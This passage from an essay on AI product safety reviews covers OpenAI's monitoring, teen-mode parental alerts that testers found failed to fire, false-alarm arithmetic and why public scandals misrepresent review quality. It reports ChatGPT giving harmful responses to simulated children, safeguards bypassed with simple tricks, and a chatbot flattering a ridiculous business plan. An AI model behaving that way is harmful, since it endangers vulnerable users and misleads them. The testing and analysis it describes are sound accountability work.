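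More monitoring would mean less privacy. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people were already reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some very personal, for the separate purpose of improving OpenAI's models. Many users would presumably object to having more of their prompts read, even for their own protection. OpenAI plans to have software detect safety problems, so that only critical cases reach a small, carefully vetted team.

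OpenAI has also tried to detect risks that become clear only over time. It gives ChatGPT "safety summaries", which supply context about possible danger during a conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the summaries and those written without them. The summaries therefore don't seem to make the product much worse for users, which may make them easier to keep. But they cover only self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

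#### Alerts that didn't arrive

OpenAI lets parents receive alerts when a child may be in serious danger. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger protections. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testers who posed as 13-year-olds on accounts linked to a parent. One talked about harming herself for 15 minutes, and another wrote about making a plan to end her life. Even after an hour of such conversations, the parent received no alert. The Los Angeles Times reported the findings in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

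A second group reached a similar conclusion in November. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) summarises tests by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a non-profit. The Center classed 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated children as harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to bypass the safeguards. The promised alerts failed in almost all cases. The group says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit, so it isn't a neutral tester, but Common Sense Media found the same fault separately.

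Part of the difficulty is that sensitive alerts produce many false alarms. If 100 out of 100,000 teenagers are in a real crisis in a given week, software that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send parents 90 correct alerts and 999 mistaken ones. Some of the mistaken alerts would expose a private conversation to a parent the teenager had good reason not to tell. A company might reasonably set a high threshold to avoid this, but that doesn't excuse missing a child who plainly describes a plan.

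OpenAI reached the fourth of the five steps from concern to a better outcome, because the product included the alerts. The tests suggest that the alerts often failed at the fifth. Someone who checked only whether OpenAI had kept its promise to add them would have counted them as a success.

### Which cases become public

In nearly all of these cases, the company released something harmful and changed it after users, journalists, families or a regulator complained. These cases are a poor guide to how often internal review fails, because a failed review is much more likely to become public than a successful one.

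Suppose two companies each design 50 features a year that would seriously hurt users. The careful company's reviewers stop 45 of them, and the careless company's reviewers stop none. If one in five harmful launches becomes public, outsiders will hear about one failure at the careful company and ten at the careless one. They won't hear about the 45 features the careful company stopped, so every case they can study at either company will be one in which review failed.

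Scandal counts would help to distinguish the two companies only if both had designed similar numbers of risky features, and outsiders rarely know how many each designed. A company with few scandals may have good reviewers, low-risk products or few users.

Some harms also get more publicity than others. A chatbot's praise for a ridiculous business plan is easy to share as a screenshot, and a death can lead to a lawsuit, but dependence that develops slowly rarely leads to either. Public cases therefore leave out many successful reviews and probably many slow harms, so they can't show whether companies are better or worse at this work than they appear.

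Outsiders know about adult mode only because OpenAI announced it before shelving it. If the wellbeing council had raised its objection a few months earlier and persuaded the company, the public might never have heard of the feature. Companies could correct some of this bias by publishing a yearly list of features they dropped or changed because of a review. They would have to describe each feature in enough detail for outsiders to judge it, because otherwise they could fill the list with ideas they never seriously meant to release.
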